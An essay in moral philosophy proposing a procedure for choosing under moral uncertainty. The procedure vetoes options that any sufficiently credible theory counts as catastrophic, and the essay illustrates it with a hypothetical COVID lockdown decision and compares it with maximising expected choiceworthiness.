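# Choosing under moral uncertainty with catastrophe thresholds and a default action

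## The problem and the parts of the procedure

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which ethical theory is right, and it can remain even when all the facts are known. The members of a government might know exactly what a carbon tax would cost people alive today and how much it would help people born later, but still not know how to weigh the two groups against each other. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give this example in *Moral Uncertainty* and regard such uncertainty as normal, because ethics is difficult and thoughtful people disagree about it.

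One way to choose in that situation is to rule out every option that counts as catastrophic under any ethical theory worth taking seriously, then choose among the rest. The decision-maker also names one low-impact option in advance as a fallback. The parts of this procedure come from separate bodies of work: the philosophy of moral uncertainty, the study of satisficing (settling for an option that is good enough), debates about how duty-based ethics should handle risk, bargaining theory, and machine ethics, which concerns moral constraints on automated systems.

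According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Catholic theologians argued over the underlying question in the seventeenth century. Jansenists held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the subject late in the twentieth century, and the literature has grown steadily since Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* appeared in 2000.

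### Credence and choiceworthiness

Credence is the degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a decision-maker has in a theory. Someone with credence 0.3 in utilitarianism thinks it has a 30% chance of being right.

An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to one moral theory. Some theories only rank options from best to worst. Others also fix the relative size of the gaps between options, so that the step from the worst option to the middle one might be three times the step from the middle one to the best. Even then, the zero point and the unit are conventions, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the theory. Much of the trouble described below arises because the zero point and unit can be chosen freely.

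### Whether moral uncertainty matters

Some philosophers hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral theory and the person's beliefs about the facts, but not on their credences in moral theories. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that if people ought to act on their moral credences, then someone who is certain of a false morality and acts on it has done as they ought and escapes blame. Harman's counterexample is Max, who is plainly to blame for killing innocent people for a Mafia "family", even though he sincerely believes that loyalty requires it. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, argues that a cook who adds syrup from a bottle that might contain arsenic is reckless, but a diner who eats steak while slightly unsure whether eating meat is wrong does nothing wrong if eating meat is in fact permissible. A diner who abstained purely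 to avoid possible wrongdoing would have a fetish for rightness as such instead of a concern for the things that matter morally. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, adds, more tentatively, that anyone may be able to learn basic moral truths through reflection alone, which would make ignorance of them unlike ignorance of what is in a bottle.

The best reply is an example from MacAskill and colleagues, in which a doctor named Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole vial would bring Anne to a welfare level of 50, or Charlotte to 100. Splitting it would leave each of them at 49. Susan is evenly divided between the view that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and the view that it does not count at all. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, while giving the whole vial to either patient is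 right on one view and extremely wrong on the other. A conscientious doctor would surely split it, although neither view ranks that option first. So there seems to be a sense of "ought" that takes moral doubt into account.

The specific charges can also be answered. Susan's excuse is that she has tried hard to find out what is right; certainty like Max's would not excuse her. She can care about both her patients and acting rightly, so the charge of fetishism wrongly assumes that she must choose between them. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, answers Harman by appealing to the credences that people's evidence supports instead of the credences they happen to have. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, answers Hedden by pointing out that moral truths might be accessible in principle and still be out of reach for a serious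 person who has to decide.

These replies probably suffice for public decisions. Weatherson sets public policy aside because a legislator who bans meat or abortion also runs a moral risk, so "play it safe" gives no clear advice. But anyone who wants to let unlikely theories veto options has to address another of Harman's cases. Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive. After listening to some conservative speeches, he has credence 0.1 in a view on which teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong, and credence 0.9 that breaking his promise would be wrong, but not very seriously. Harman thinks Bob should obviously teach her.

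### The lockdown decision

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to decide whether to close shops, schools and other public places. They were uncertain about the facts, such as how well a lockdown would work. They were also morally uncertain about how to weigh health against liberty, or the interests of one part of the population against those of another. Van de Poel isolates the moral uncertainty by assuming that the government knows the consequences of each option and is unsure only how to evaluate them. The government has some credence in each of three theories. The utilitarian theory favours the greatest benefit for the greatest number in the long run. The social justice theory gives special weight to protecting the most vulnerable, such as elderly people who are already ill. The libertarian theory permits only minimal infringements of people's rights and freedoms, and only in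 response to an imminent danger. The options' scores under these theories are hypothetical.

| Option | Utilitarian (credence 0.3) | Social justice (credence 0.5) | Libertarian (credence 0.2) | Expected choiceworthiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

The last column applies the best-developed rule in the field, maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), which MacAskill and colleagues defend. Multiply each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total:

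- No lockdown: 0.3 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 9 + 5 + 12 = 26
- Partial lockdown: 0.3 × 50 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 15 + 10 + 1 = 26
- Full lockdown: 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = 6 + 25 + 0 = 31

Full lockdown ranks highest. The standard way to handle factual risk is to weight each possible outcome by its probability, and the rule applies the same method to moral theories. Its main attraction is that it takes into account both how likely a theory is to be right and how much is at stake if it is.

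My Favourite Theory is a simpler rule: follow only the theory in which one has most credence. Here that is social justice, at 0.5, so the rule again selects full lockdown. It needs no arithmetic across theories, and a government using it can give straightforward reasons for its choice. But it ignores stakes. Someone with credence 0.51 that an act is slightly better than the alternative, and 0.49 that it is monstrous, would have to do it under this rule. The rule also depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the government notices that its social justice theory comes in two versions, each with credence 0.25, which agree about lockdowns and differ only on some remote question. Utilitarianism, at 0.3, now has the most credence, so the rule selects partial lockdown, although nothing about the pandemic or the government's view of it has changed. Johan Gustafsson, who defended My Favourite Theory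 with Olle Torpman in 2014, gave it up in 2022 for a different reason. It can recommend a series of choices that every theory the person takes seriously ranks below an available alternative.

### Why avoid trading theories off

MEC treats a point of libertarian choiceworthiness as equal to a point of utilitarian choiceworthiness. That is an intertheoretic comparison, a claim that an amount of value in one theory equals, exceeds or falls short of an amount in another, and it is hard to see what could make such a claim true. The lockdown result turns out to depend on it heavily. Multiply the libertarian scores by one and a half, to 90, 7.5 and 0. Libertarianism still ranks the options as before, with the same relative gaps between them. The expected scores, however, become 32 for no lockdown, 26.5 for partial lockdown and 31 for full lockdown, and no lockdown wins. Any factor above about 1.42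 is enough to overturn the original answer. (Adding a constant does no such harm, because it raises every option's total by the same amount.)

Hedden shows that a natural-looking choice of scale can give very bad results. Suppose someone is unsure whether a world's value lies in its total or average happiness, and is offered a policy that raises the population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. If the average is now x, the policy gains 6 billion times x on the total view and loses half of x on the average view. MEC then favours the policy unless the person's credence in the total view is below roughly one in twelve billion. One could multiply the average view's scores by some large number to offset this difference in scale, but neither theory specifies which number to use.

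Some theories fit the arithmetic even less well. Hedden gives the example of an absolute prohibition on murder, which forbids taking any risk of murdering someone, however small, for a chance to save a life. No finite score for murder can represent this prohibition. An infinitely negative score could, but then even a tiny credence in the prohibition would outweigh everything else. This is an extreme form of fanaticism, where a very improbable theory or outcome controls a decision because its stakes are enormous.

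Van de Poel's own main complaint is that combining credences and scores into a single sum makes it unclear how the moral considerations behind them weighed against each other. A government that imposes a full lockdown owes people a better explanation than "you can calculate it for yourself".

MacAskill and colleagues, who defend MEC, restrict the rule to theories whose scores are comparable and use other methods elsewhere. They also suggest that there may be a single scale of choiceworthiness for all theories' verdicts. Van de Poel answers that a government could know that such a scale exists and still not know which numbers to write in the table. This seems right as a practical matter, so there is still reason to look for rules that never add one theory's score to another's.

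### The procedure stated and run

The exclusion procedure takes these inputs:

- a set of options;
- a set of theories, each of which gives every option *a* a choiceworthiness score, written *cᵢ(a)* for theory *i*;
- a credence *pᵢ* in each theory;
- a catastrophe threshold *tᵢ* for each theory, the level of choiceworthiness below which that theory counts an option as catastrophic;
- a credence floor *f*, the minimum credence a theory needs before it may veto an option;
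- a default action *d*, the option named in advance as the fallback, usually the one thought to change least.

An option *a* is permissible if *cᵢ(a)* ≥ *tᵢ* for every theory with *pᵢ* ≥ *f*. A score below the threshold for any one of these theories removes the option, which is called a veto. The remaining options form the permissible set.

The procedure can apply the catastrophe test to the default action like any other option, but then the permissible set may be empty. Alternatively, it can exempt the default, which guarantees at least one permissible option but risks keeping one that a credible theory counts as catastrophic.

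The lockdown example uses thresholds of 25 for the utilitarian theory, 15 for social justice and 3 for the libertarian theory, with a floor of 0.1, so that all three theories may veto. These numbers are illustrative. Van de Poel's scores come with no thresholds, floor or default.

| Option | Utilitarian (threshold 25) | Social justice (threshold 15) | Libertarian (threshold 3) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
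| No lockdown | 30, passes | 10, fails | 60, passes | removed |
| Partial lockdown | 50, passes | 20, passes | 5, passes | permissible |
| Full lockdown | 20, fails | 50, passes | 0, fails | removed |

Only partial lockdown passes the test. Two vetoes rule out full lockdown, the top option under both MEC and My Favourite Theory. If the government had named "no lockdown" as its default and exempted it from the test, both "no lockdown" and partial lockdown would be permissible.

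No step in the procedure compares one theory's scores with another's. If we again multiply the libertarian scores and threshold by one and a half, the threshold becomes 4.5. Partial lockdown then scores 7.5 and still passes, while full lockdown scores 0 and still fails. The procedure can also include a theory that only ranks options, provided we can say where in its ranking catastrophe begins. The government can give reasons of the kind van de Poel asks for, too. It rejected having no lockdown because that would have abandoned the most vulnerable, and full lockdown because that would have done too much harm to general welfare and liberty.

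The outcome in this example depends on where the thresholds are set. If the utilitarian threshold were lowered to 20 and the libertarian one to 0, full lockdown would pass too. MEC requires a judgement about exchange rates between theories, while this procedure requires one about where each theory's catastrophes start. The second judgement is arguably easier to make and to defend in public, since people who hold a theory can be asked what they would find intolerable.

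The floor matters nearly as much. Without one, any theory with credence above zero can veto an option, and the rule comes close to the Jansenist position. In Bob's case, if he gives a veto to a theory with credence 0.1 and sets its threshold so that a grave wrong counts as catastrophic, the view he picked up from the speeches rules out teaching Sue to drive but not breaking his promise, which is a lesser wrong. A floor of 0.15 would remove that veto. So would Sepielli's requirement that credences fit the evidence, assuming that the evidence for the speaker's view is as poor as it looks. But a high floor also removes the vetoes of respectable theories. In the lockdown case, a floor of 0.4 would leave only social justice with a veto, and full lockdown would again be permissible alongside partial lockdown. Because the floor applies to each theory separately, splitting a theory into versions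 can also remove its veto, much as splitting can stop a theory from being the favourite.

Van de Poel distrusts decision rules of this sort but comes close to the procedure's central idea, suggesting that decision-makers imagine how a choice might turn out, assess each scenario using several theories, and try to avoid scenarios that are "unacceptable on any credible moral theory". This would be part of a wider deliberation that treats theories as sources of complementary reasons. Van de Poel thinks it is a mistake to assume that exactly one theory is right and then add credences at the end. The exclusion procedure makes that assumption when it assigns credences, but relies on it less than MEC does, because credences only determine which theories are over the floor and may veto.

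### What is permissible and what is best

MEC ranks all the options and so identifies a best one. The exclusion procedure only separates the options that remain open from those it excludes, without ranking the options within either group.

An option is in the permissible set if it is not catastrophic according to any theory above the floor. MacAskill and colleagues mostly use "permissible" in a stronger sense, for an option that no alternative beats according to a given theory. In that sense, partial lockdown is permissible only on the utilitarian theory, because full lockdown ranks higher on the social justice theory and no lockdown ranks higher on libertarianism. Partial lockdown is still in the permissible set, and Susan's split vial would be too if the thresholds were drawn between "slightly wrong" and "extremely wrong".

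An option can therefore be the only permissible one and still do badly by other measures. Partial lockdown ties for last place under MEC, 5 points behind full lockdown. On the social justice theory, in which the government has half its credence, it scores 20 against full lockdown's 50. People who trust the comparisons behind MEC will see the 5 points as a real moral loss, accepted to respect thresholds that might have been set differently, while people who distrust those comparisons will deny that the points measure anything.

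MEC also cannot always settle the choice if a decision-maker returns to it to choose within the permissible set, because options can tie. When no lockdown is the exempt default, the set contains no lockdown and partial lockdown, which both have an expected choiceworthiness of exactly 26.

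## Setting a catastrophe threshold for each theory

The thresholds in the lockdown example were only illustrative, and a real government would need reasons for the ones it chose. The nearest existing work is on satisficing, an idea that began with Herbert Simon and, as Byron notes in *Introduction*, has influenced fields from economics to evolutionary biology. A satisficer sets a threshold for outcomes that are good enough. A catastrophe threshold is lower, since many outcomes are neither good enough nor catastrophic, but setting either one requires choosing a baseline to measure it from.

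### Absolute and relative thresholds

Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, distinguishes two meanings of "good enough". In absolute-level satisficing, an outcome is good enough if it lies above a fixed level of goodness. In comparative satisficing, it must be reasonably close to the best outcome available. If things are bad now and the best option would lift them somewhat above the fixed level, neither view requires that option. If no option reaches the fixed level, absolute-level satisficing requires the best available option, while comparative satisficing requires only a reasonable share of the possible improvement. If things are already above the fixed level, absolute-level satisficing requires nothing more, but comparative satisficing still requires a reasonable share of any possible improvement.

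A catastrophe threshold can follow either model, and the procedure's default action provides another point to measure from. If *kᵢ* is the shortfall that theory *i* tolerates, an option *a* passes that theory's test when:

- with an absolute threshold, *cᵢ(a)* ≥ *tᵢ*, where *tᵢ* is a fixed level;
- with a best-relative threshold, *cᵢ(a)* ≥ *cᵢ(b)* − *kᵢ*, where *b* is the available option that theory *i* scores highest;
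- with a default-relative threshold, *cᵢ(a)* ≥ *cᵢ(d)* − *kᵢ*, where *d* is the default action.

Suppose the tolerated shortfalls are 25 for the utilitarian theory, 35 for social justice and 57 for the libertarian theory. These numbers are also illustrative, and they initially set the best-relative thresholds at 25, 15 and 3, as before. Now suppose someone proposes a fourth option, a compulsory testing and tracking scheme, which scores 80 on the utilitarian theory, 30 on social justice and 0 on the libertarian theory.

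| Type of threshold | Utilitarian | Social justice | Libertarian | Permissible set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute | 25 | 15 | 3 | Partial lockdown |
| Best-relative | 25 | 15 | 3 | Partial lockdown |
| Best-relative, testing scheme added | 55 | 15 | 3 | None |
| Default-relative, default is no lockdown | 5 | −25 | 3 | No lockdown, partial lockdown |
| Default-relative, default is partial lockdown | 25 | −15 | −52 | No lockdown, partial lockdown |
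| Default-relative, default is full lockdown | −5 | 15 | −57 | Partial lockdown, full lockdown |

The government can't choose the testing scheme, because it fails the libertarian test. But the scheme still raises the best utilitarian score from 50 to 80, which raises the utilitarian threshold from 50 − 25 = 25 to 80 − 25 = 55. Partial lockdown scores 50, so it now counts as a utilitarian catastrophe, even though neither it nor its effects have changed. If the thresholds were absolute, adding the scheme wouldn't change them.

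When thresholds are set relative to the default, whether an option is permitted depends on the government's current policy. With these numbers, a government that has no lockdown is not permitted to impose a full one, and a government that already has a full lockdown is not permitted to lift it entirely. Default-relative thresholds also give very little protection to a theory on which the default already scores badly. In the bottom row, the default is full lockdown, which scores 0 on the libertarian theory, so the libertarian threshold drops to −57 and rules out nothing.

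Hurka rejects comparative satisficing, at least where the good in question is something like happiness. If you can relieve all of someone's intense pain without sacrificing anything, the view lets you relieve only a reasonable part of it. Best-relative thresholds have a related fault. If every option leaves people in agony, the least bad one passes, and so does anything close to it. Falling short of the best option means missing an opportunity, which may or may not be a disaster. An absolute threshold seems closer to what people mean by a catastrophe, but every option can fail it, and the procedure then needs a further rule. A default-relative threshold makes most sense for theories about change, such as one that says the gravest wrong is leaving people worse off than they would otherwise have been.

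Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, argues against a different kind of absolute threshold, a limit on how much morality can require of a person. Someone stuck on a railway line must not blow up an approaching train full of passengers, even to save their own life, so no sacrifice seems too great to require in every case. A small sacrifice can also be too much to require. For example, you needn't go out in bad weather to give a neighbour a spare bouquet that they would mildly enjoy. Weber concludes that the threshold should apply to the ratio between the extra good an action does and the extra burden it imposes.

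A catastrophe threshold on a single effect would be open to the same objection. For example, a ban on closing shops for over a month would apply equally to mild flu and plague. A threshold on choiceworthiness avoids this if each theory's scores already reflect the stakes. The libertarian theory in the example allows some infringements of liberty when danger is imminent, so a full lockdown should score higher under it in a deadlier pandemic, and the threshold doesn't need to change. Weber's ratio would be harder to use here because, if the utilitarian theory measured the good and the libertarian theory measured the burden, the ratio would be an exchange rate between theories.

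### What the threshold means in different theories

The question of which options are acceptable is natural for a deontologist, whose theory consists largely of duties and prohibitions, but van de Poel finds it more artificial for utilitarianism. If only the option with the highest utility is permissible, the utilitarian threshold in the lockdown case is 50, and every option except partial lockdown is a utilitarian catastrophe. If a utilitarian permits other options too, it is unclear where to set the threshold.

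Hurka's discussion suggests one answer, since absolute levels are plausible when the good is a state of mind such as contentment. In an example from Michael Slote, who introduced satisficing into ethics, a person who has had a good lunch does nothing wrong by not fetching a free chocolate bar. Someone in misery has a claim to help that this person lacks. So a utilitarian could tie the threshold to misery and count an option as catastrophic if it pushes large numbers of people into lives of severe suffering. Hurka finds no comparable stopping point for achievement or knowledge, because a Bach or an Einstein who met any ordinary standard with little effort would still have a duty to do more. That matters less for a catastrophe threshold, because someone can deny that any amount of knowledge is enough and still think it would be catastrophic for a civilisation to lose its libraries.

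For a deontologist, an option falls below the threshold if it violates a grave constraint, such as the prohibition on torturing an innocent person. This assumes that some violations are worse than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, some philosophers doubt that intrinsically wrong acts come in degrees, but if they don't, it is hard to explain why some duties outweigh others or why some wrongs deserve more punishment. If wrongs do come in degrees, torture can fall below the threshold without breaking a promise doing so too. An absolutist would veto torture whatever the consequences, even if it were the only way to find a hidden nuclear device and save a million people.

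Most people find that last verdict hard to accept, and threshold deontology, also called moderate deontology, is meant to avoid it. On this view, a constraint holds until the consequences of respecting it become dire enough. For example, torturing a person might be forbidden if it would save two lives but allowed if it would save a thousand. Some versions set the same threshold for every constraint. Others set a higher threshold for more serious wrongs, so that it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby.

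A constraint's yielding point is the amount of harm that must be at stake before the constraint gives way. It differs from a catastrophe threshold, but it determines what the theory will veto. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, discusses Anthony Ellis's series of cases in which terrorists will kill hostages unless you murder an innocent person. The murder would save one hostage in Act 1, two in Act 2, and so on up to Act 400. Cook proposes that the constraint against murder yields over a range. The murder might be wrong up to Act 49, optional from Act 50 to Act 100, and required beyond that. Such a theory would veto the murder in the early cases and nothing in the middle ones. In the later cases it might veto refusing to commit the murder, if letting hundreds of people die counts as catastrophic under the theory.

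A constraint can still matter when it is right to break it. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, compares Claudia, who gives a million dollars to save 10,000 people, with Janik, who can save 10,001 only by killing an innocent bystander who has a bomb's detonator inside them. If both are right to act, Claudia can be proud and happy, but something would be wrong with Janik if he felt the same way. He should feel a kind of remorse that involves recognising both that he had to kill and that he did it to somebody, and he may owe reparations. A pass-or-fail test doesn't record any of this. Partial lockdown passes the libertarian test with a score of 5, but the government may still owe something to the people whose shops it closes.

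A theory that only ranks options can't identify where catastrophe begins, because it has no measure of how much worse one option is than another. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives the example of a choice between giving $5,000 to charity, giving $4,999, and bombing a school. Such a theory would rank the options in that order, but it couldn't represent the second as slightly worse than the first and the third as far worse than both. A decision-maker could rule out whatever comes last, but this would rule out the $4,999 gift if bombing the school were not an option. It would be better to name a benchmark, such as bombing a school, and rule out anything the theory ranks level with it or lower. The decision-maker would have to choose this benchmark, since the theory doesn't provide one.

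*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* then suggests that there may be few credible theories of this kind. More plausibly, many theories may have imprecise scores, which are best represented as ranges. If the libertarian score for some option ran from 2 to 6, a threshold of 3 would fall inside the range. A cautious government would veto the option because part of the range is below 3, while a permissive one would veto it only if the whole range were below 3.

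### Changing a theory's scale

The main technical advantage of thresholds is that rescaling a theory's scores, along with its threshold, doesn't change which options are permissible. Multiplying the libertarian scores by one and a half changed MEC's choice but not the permissible set. If they are multiplied by ten instead, the expected scores become 134 for no lockdown, 35 for partial lockdown and 31 for full lockdown, so MEC selects no lockdown by a wide margin. The libertarian threshold becomes 30, and the permissible set still contains only partial lockdown. The same holds for any positive multiplier *m* and any constant *r*, because *m* × *cᵢ(a)* + *r* ≥ *m* × *tᵢ* + *r* exactly when *cᵢ(a)* ≥ *tᵢ*. It also holds for any other change that keeps the order of the scores, as long as the change applies to the threshold too, since the test depends only on whether an option's score reaches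 the threshold.

MEC uses the Borda count for theories that only rank options. An option gets one point for coming last, two for coming next to last, and so on. Van de Poel applies this to the lockdown case and gets expected scores of 1.7 for no lockdown, 2.3 for partial lockdown and 2 for full lockdown, so partial lockdown wins. But as van de Poel points out, adding the points still treats them as comparable between theories, so that one place in the libertarian ranking counts as much as one place in the utilitarian ranking.

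The invariance holds only if the threshold moves with the scores. Suppose an official adds 10 to every libertarian score, which should make no difference, but leaves the threshold at 3. Full lockdown then rises from 0 to 10 and passes. Defining the threshold by an outcome, such as confining healthy people to their homes for a year, and then finding its number on whatever scale is in use is safer.

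### Whether thresholds compare theories after all

If the government lowers the social justice threshold from 15 to 10, the no-lockdown policy, which scores exactly 10, becomes permissible alongside partial lockdown. The social justice theory and its scores haven't changed, but the theory no longer rules out its lowest-scoring policy. The higher a theory's threshold, the more power it has over the decision. A critic of MEC might complain that choosing a scale for a theory secretly decides how much influence that theory has, and a critic of the exclusion procedure can make much the same complaint about choosing a threshold.

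Separating two kinds of comparison helps show how strong this objection is. We can compare units, meaning how large a gain on one theory is relative to a gain on another, or levels, meaning how good or bad an option is on one theory relative to an option on another. MEC needs comparisons of units. Van de Poel observes that maximin, which picks the option whose lowest score on any theory is highest, needs comparisons of levels. In the lockdown case, the lowest scores are 10 for no lockdown, 5 for partial lockdown and 0 for full lockdown. Maximin selects no lockdown, but only because it treats 10 points of social justice as better than 5 points of libertarian choiceworthiness.

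When at least one option passes every theory's test, the exclusion procedure amounts to maximin on a two-point scale. An option scores 1 on each theory whose test it passes and 0 on each theory whose test it fails, and the permissible options are those whose lowest score is 1. Thresholds therefore seem to require comparisons of levels across theories, as maximin does, but only at a single point on each theory's scale.

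A defender can reply that the two-point marks don't have to mean the same thing in every theory. A fire inspector and a food inspector can each close a restaurant without anyone working out how many cockroaches are as bad as a blocked exit. Similarly, we could draw a line for each theory on its own terms, and "catastrophic" would just mean "below that line". This reply works up to a point, but somebody had to decide that both inspectors could close restaurants and how strict each should be. If the food inspector began closing kitchens over a single dirty spoon, we would call the standard too strict, presumably because a dirty spoon is much less serious than the other things that close restaurants.

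One response is to try to make the theories comparable. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes a proposal by Jacob Ross for finding a common unit by taking two possibilities on which the theories agree and treating the difference in value between them as the same in both theories. Setting thresholds would require only one outcome that is catastrophic according to every theory, because each theory's threshold could then be its own score for that outcome. This could work for theories with something in common, but there might be no such outcome for a theory on which only happiness matters and one on which only virtue matters.

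A more mechanical method would set every theory's threshold at the same fraction of its range, for example a quarter of the way from its worst option to its best. The libertarian scores run from 0 to 60, so that threshold would be 15. Partial lockdown would then fail, and no option would pass all three tests. Ted Lockhart proposed a similar way to make theories comparable, which treats their best available options as equally good and their worst as equally bad. Under the mechanical method, every theory that doesn't score all the options equally would count at least one as catastrophic, even in a choice between two charitable gifts.

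So thresholds avoid exchange rates but probably don't avoid all intertheoretic comparison. Someone who rejects all such comparisons could still use the procedure by treating the distribution of vetoes as a political question about who may block what, without implying that one theory's catastrophes are as grave as another's. But they could then criticise a theory's threshold only from within that theory.

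### Who sets the thresholds

The people who hold a theory know it best, but they also have a reason to set its threshold too high. Every increase gives their theory more power and has no downside for them unless it leaves the government with no permissible option. In the lockdown case, libertarians could eliminate partial lockdown by raising their threshold from 3 to 6.

On an honest reading of some theories, nearly everything might count as catastrophic. If any preventable death is a catastrophe under a theory, the theory may veto every option in a pandemic. A credence floor helps only if such a theory is also very improbable. A better safeguard would be to test the threshold on ordinary decisions, for example by asking someone who says that closing a shop is catastrophic whether closing one that fails a fire inspection is catastrophic too. If the answer is no, either the threshold is too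 high or the two closures differ in some way that the scores ought to reflect. When a theory vetoes every option, its veto doesn't help anyone choose between them, so there is a case for suspending the veto for that decision and using the theory's ranking instead.

Letting the decision-maker set the thresholds creates the opposite problem. A government that had already seen the scores and wanted to do nothing about the virus could set the social justice threshold at 10, then announce that doing nothing met every threshold. The decision-maker should therefore publish its thresholds before anyone scores the options.

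Cook suggests a more democratic method, which is to locate the point at which a constraint yields by appealing to people's commonsense moral intuitions. This is attractive for public decisions because citizens have to live with the result. But common sense already mixes concern for constraints with concern for consequences, as Cook accepts. A survey would probably reveal the commonsense threshold, whereas the procedure requires a separate threshold for each theory. One could ask people what they would find intolerable if they cared only about liberty, but many would struggle to answer.

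### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

Critics of satisficing have asked why anyone should stop at "good enough". Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, explains the objection. If one option is better than another, there is some reason to choose it, so choosing the other is appropriate only if some competing consideration supports doing so. Tucker thinks satisficers can answer this, but the exclusion procedure can mostly be defended without their answer. The government rejects full lockdown, the best option on the social justice theory, because it is catastrophic on two other theories. That is a competing consideration, and Tucker would class the choice as motivated submaximisation, which means aiming for the best but accepting less because something else matters too.

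The objection does apply to choices within the permissible set. A badly organised partial lockdown that scored 26 on the utilitarian theory, 16 on social justice and 4 on the libertarian theory would pass every test, although ordinary partial lockdown scores higher on all three. Weber criticises utility thresholds for allowing this kind of waste. Thresholds can only exclude catastrophes, so the procedure needs another rule to exclude pointless losses.

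Ellis objects that the location of the line is arbitrary. If the murder is wrong in Act 49 and permissible in Act 50, one extra life must make the difference, and Ellis thinks nobody can explain how, because the wrongness of murder and the badness of deaths can't be weighed on a single scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further puzzle from Larry Alexander. If the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, it might be permissible to pull another person into danger, because it would then be permissible to kill an innocent person to save everybody else. A government can exploit default-relative thresholds in a similar way, by making its default worse to lower the standard its policies have to meet. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney argues that thresholds on probability are arbitrary too.

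Cook replies to Ellis that the constraint yields over a range because our intuitions become uncertain over a range. We are sure that murdering one person to save two is wrong, and that doing so to save a large enough number is justified, but somewhere in between we would not blame a person for either choice. This describes the intuitions well, but we can still ask why the range begins at Act 50, just as we could ask why the constraint yields there. Cook answers that the range begins where our intuitions lose their clarity and ends where they regain it, which seems to explain roughly where the two ends are without making them precise.

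*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* discusses how much of some capacity, such as sentience or autonomy, a being needs in order to matter morally. The paper accepts that thresholds for moral status are arbitrary, meaning that there is insufficient justification for putting them at one level instead of another. It rejects the usual defence of an imprecise line, which is that the line is vague, like the one between short and tall. A threshold is vague if there are borderline cases in which the facts don't settle whether something meets it. The paper argues that crossing a threshold should make only a moderate difference to moral status, and that large differences should come from being far above or far below it.

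With a veto, by contrast, an option that scores 15 on social justice passes that theory's test, while one that scores 14 is ruled out, however well it does on the other theories. The government could soften this by giving low-scoring options a penalty that grows as their scores fall. But it would then have to weigh a social justice penalty against a libertarian one, which requires the exchange rates that thresholds were meant to avoid. A sharp line may be unavoidable if the government refuses to trade theories off against each other. It could still mark out a grey zone, say from 10 up to 20 for social justice, and debate each option within it individually. No lockdown, which scores 10, would then be debated instead of automatically vetoed.

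The exact position of a threshold often doesn't matter. With the other two thresholds in place, any social justice threshold above 10 and no higher than 20 leaves partial lockdown as the only permissible option. The libertarian threshold could be anything up to 5, and the utilitarian threshold anything up to 50, with the same result. So the government has to defend the claim that the exposure of the most vulnerable would be catastrophic with no lockdown but not under a partial lockdown. It doesn't have to prove that 15 is the right number for social justice.

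## Applying thresholds when outcomes are uncertain

So far we have scored the lockdown policies as if the government knew what each one would do. But a partial lockdown might hold back the virus, or it might fail and leave hospitals turning patients away. Almost every option carries some chance of an outcome that at least one theory counts as catastrophic. The procedure therefore needs a second threshold, which sets the highest acceptable probability of such an outcome.

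Let *qᵢ(a)* be the probability that option *a* leads to an outcome scoring below *tᵢ* on theory *i*, and let *rᵢ*, the theory's risk limit, be the highest such probability the theory allows. Option *a* passes the theory's test if *qᵢ(a)* ≤ *rᵢ*. The probability *qᵢ(a)* reflects uncertainty about the option's outcome, while *pᵢ* is the credence that theory *i* is right. Each theory's limit is checked separately here, whereas a limit on the total credence that an option is catastrophic would combine *qᵢ(a)* and *pᵢ*.

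### Why the limit can't be zero or one

A theory with a limit of zero would probably rule out every option, including the default. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, driving a friend to the airport might kill a pedestrian. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, adds that any act might break a promise that the person has forgotten. Even staying at home might break a forgotten promise to go out.

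One defence of zero tolerance limits the constraint to intentional harm. Under the doctrine of double effect, it is always wrong to harm innocent people intentionally, but not always wrong to harm them as a foreseen side effect. A pilot bombing a military target may not know whether civilians will die, but may be sure of not intending to kill them. Huemer replies that people can't be certain they have no unconscious intentions. The doctrine could be limited to conscious intentions, but a pilot who means to harm someone may still be unsure whether that person is innocent.

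If a theory instead vetoed only options that are certain to be catastrophic, the veto would almost never apply, because hardly any prediction is certain. A government could then accept a 99% chance of disaster. Basing the veto on what actually happens doesn't help either. Tarsney notes that a rule allowing an act only if it doesn't violate a constraint is no use to someone who can't tell whether it will.

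Huemer uses criminal trials to show why it is hard to choose a limit. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they didn't commit. If courts demanded absolute certainty, they would punish nobody, but under any lower standard they will eventually convict some innocent people. Anscombe's view threatens to rule out any working system of criminal justice. The same difficulty arises whenever a government permits a technology that pollutes even slightly, because somebody will almost certainly suffer serious harm. If a government counts a single death as a catastrophe, nearly every large policy will exceed any reasonable limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Sven Ove Hansson, who would instead ask whether the risk belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed to it.

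### How small risks add up

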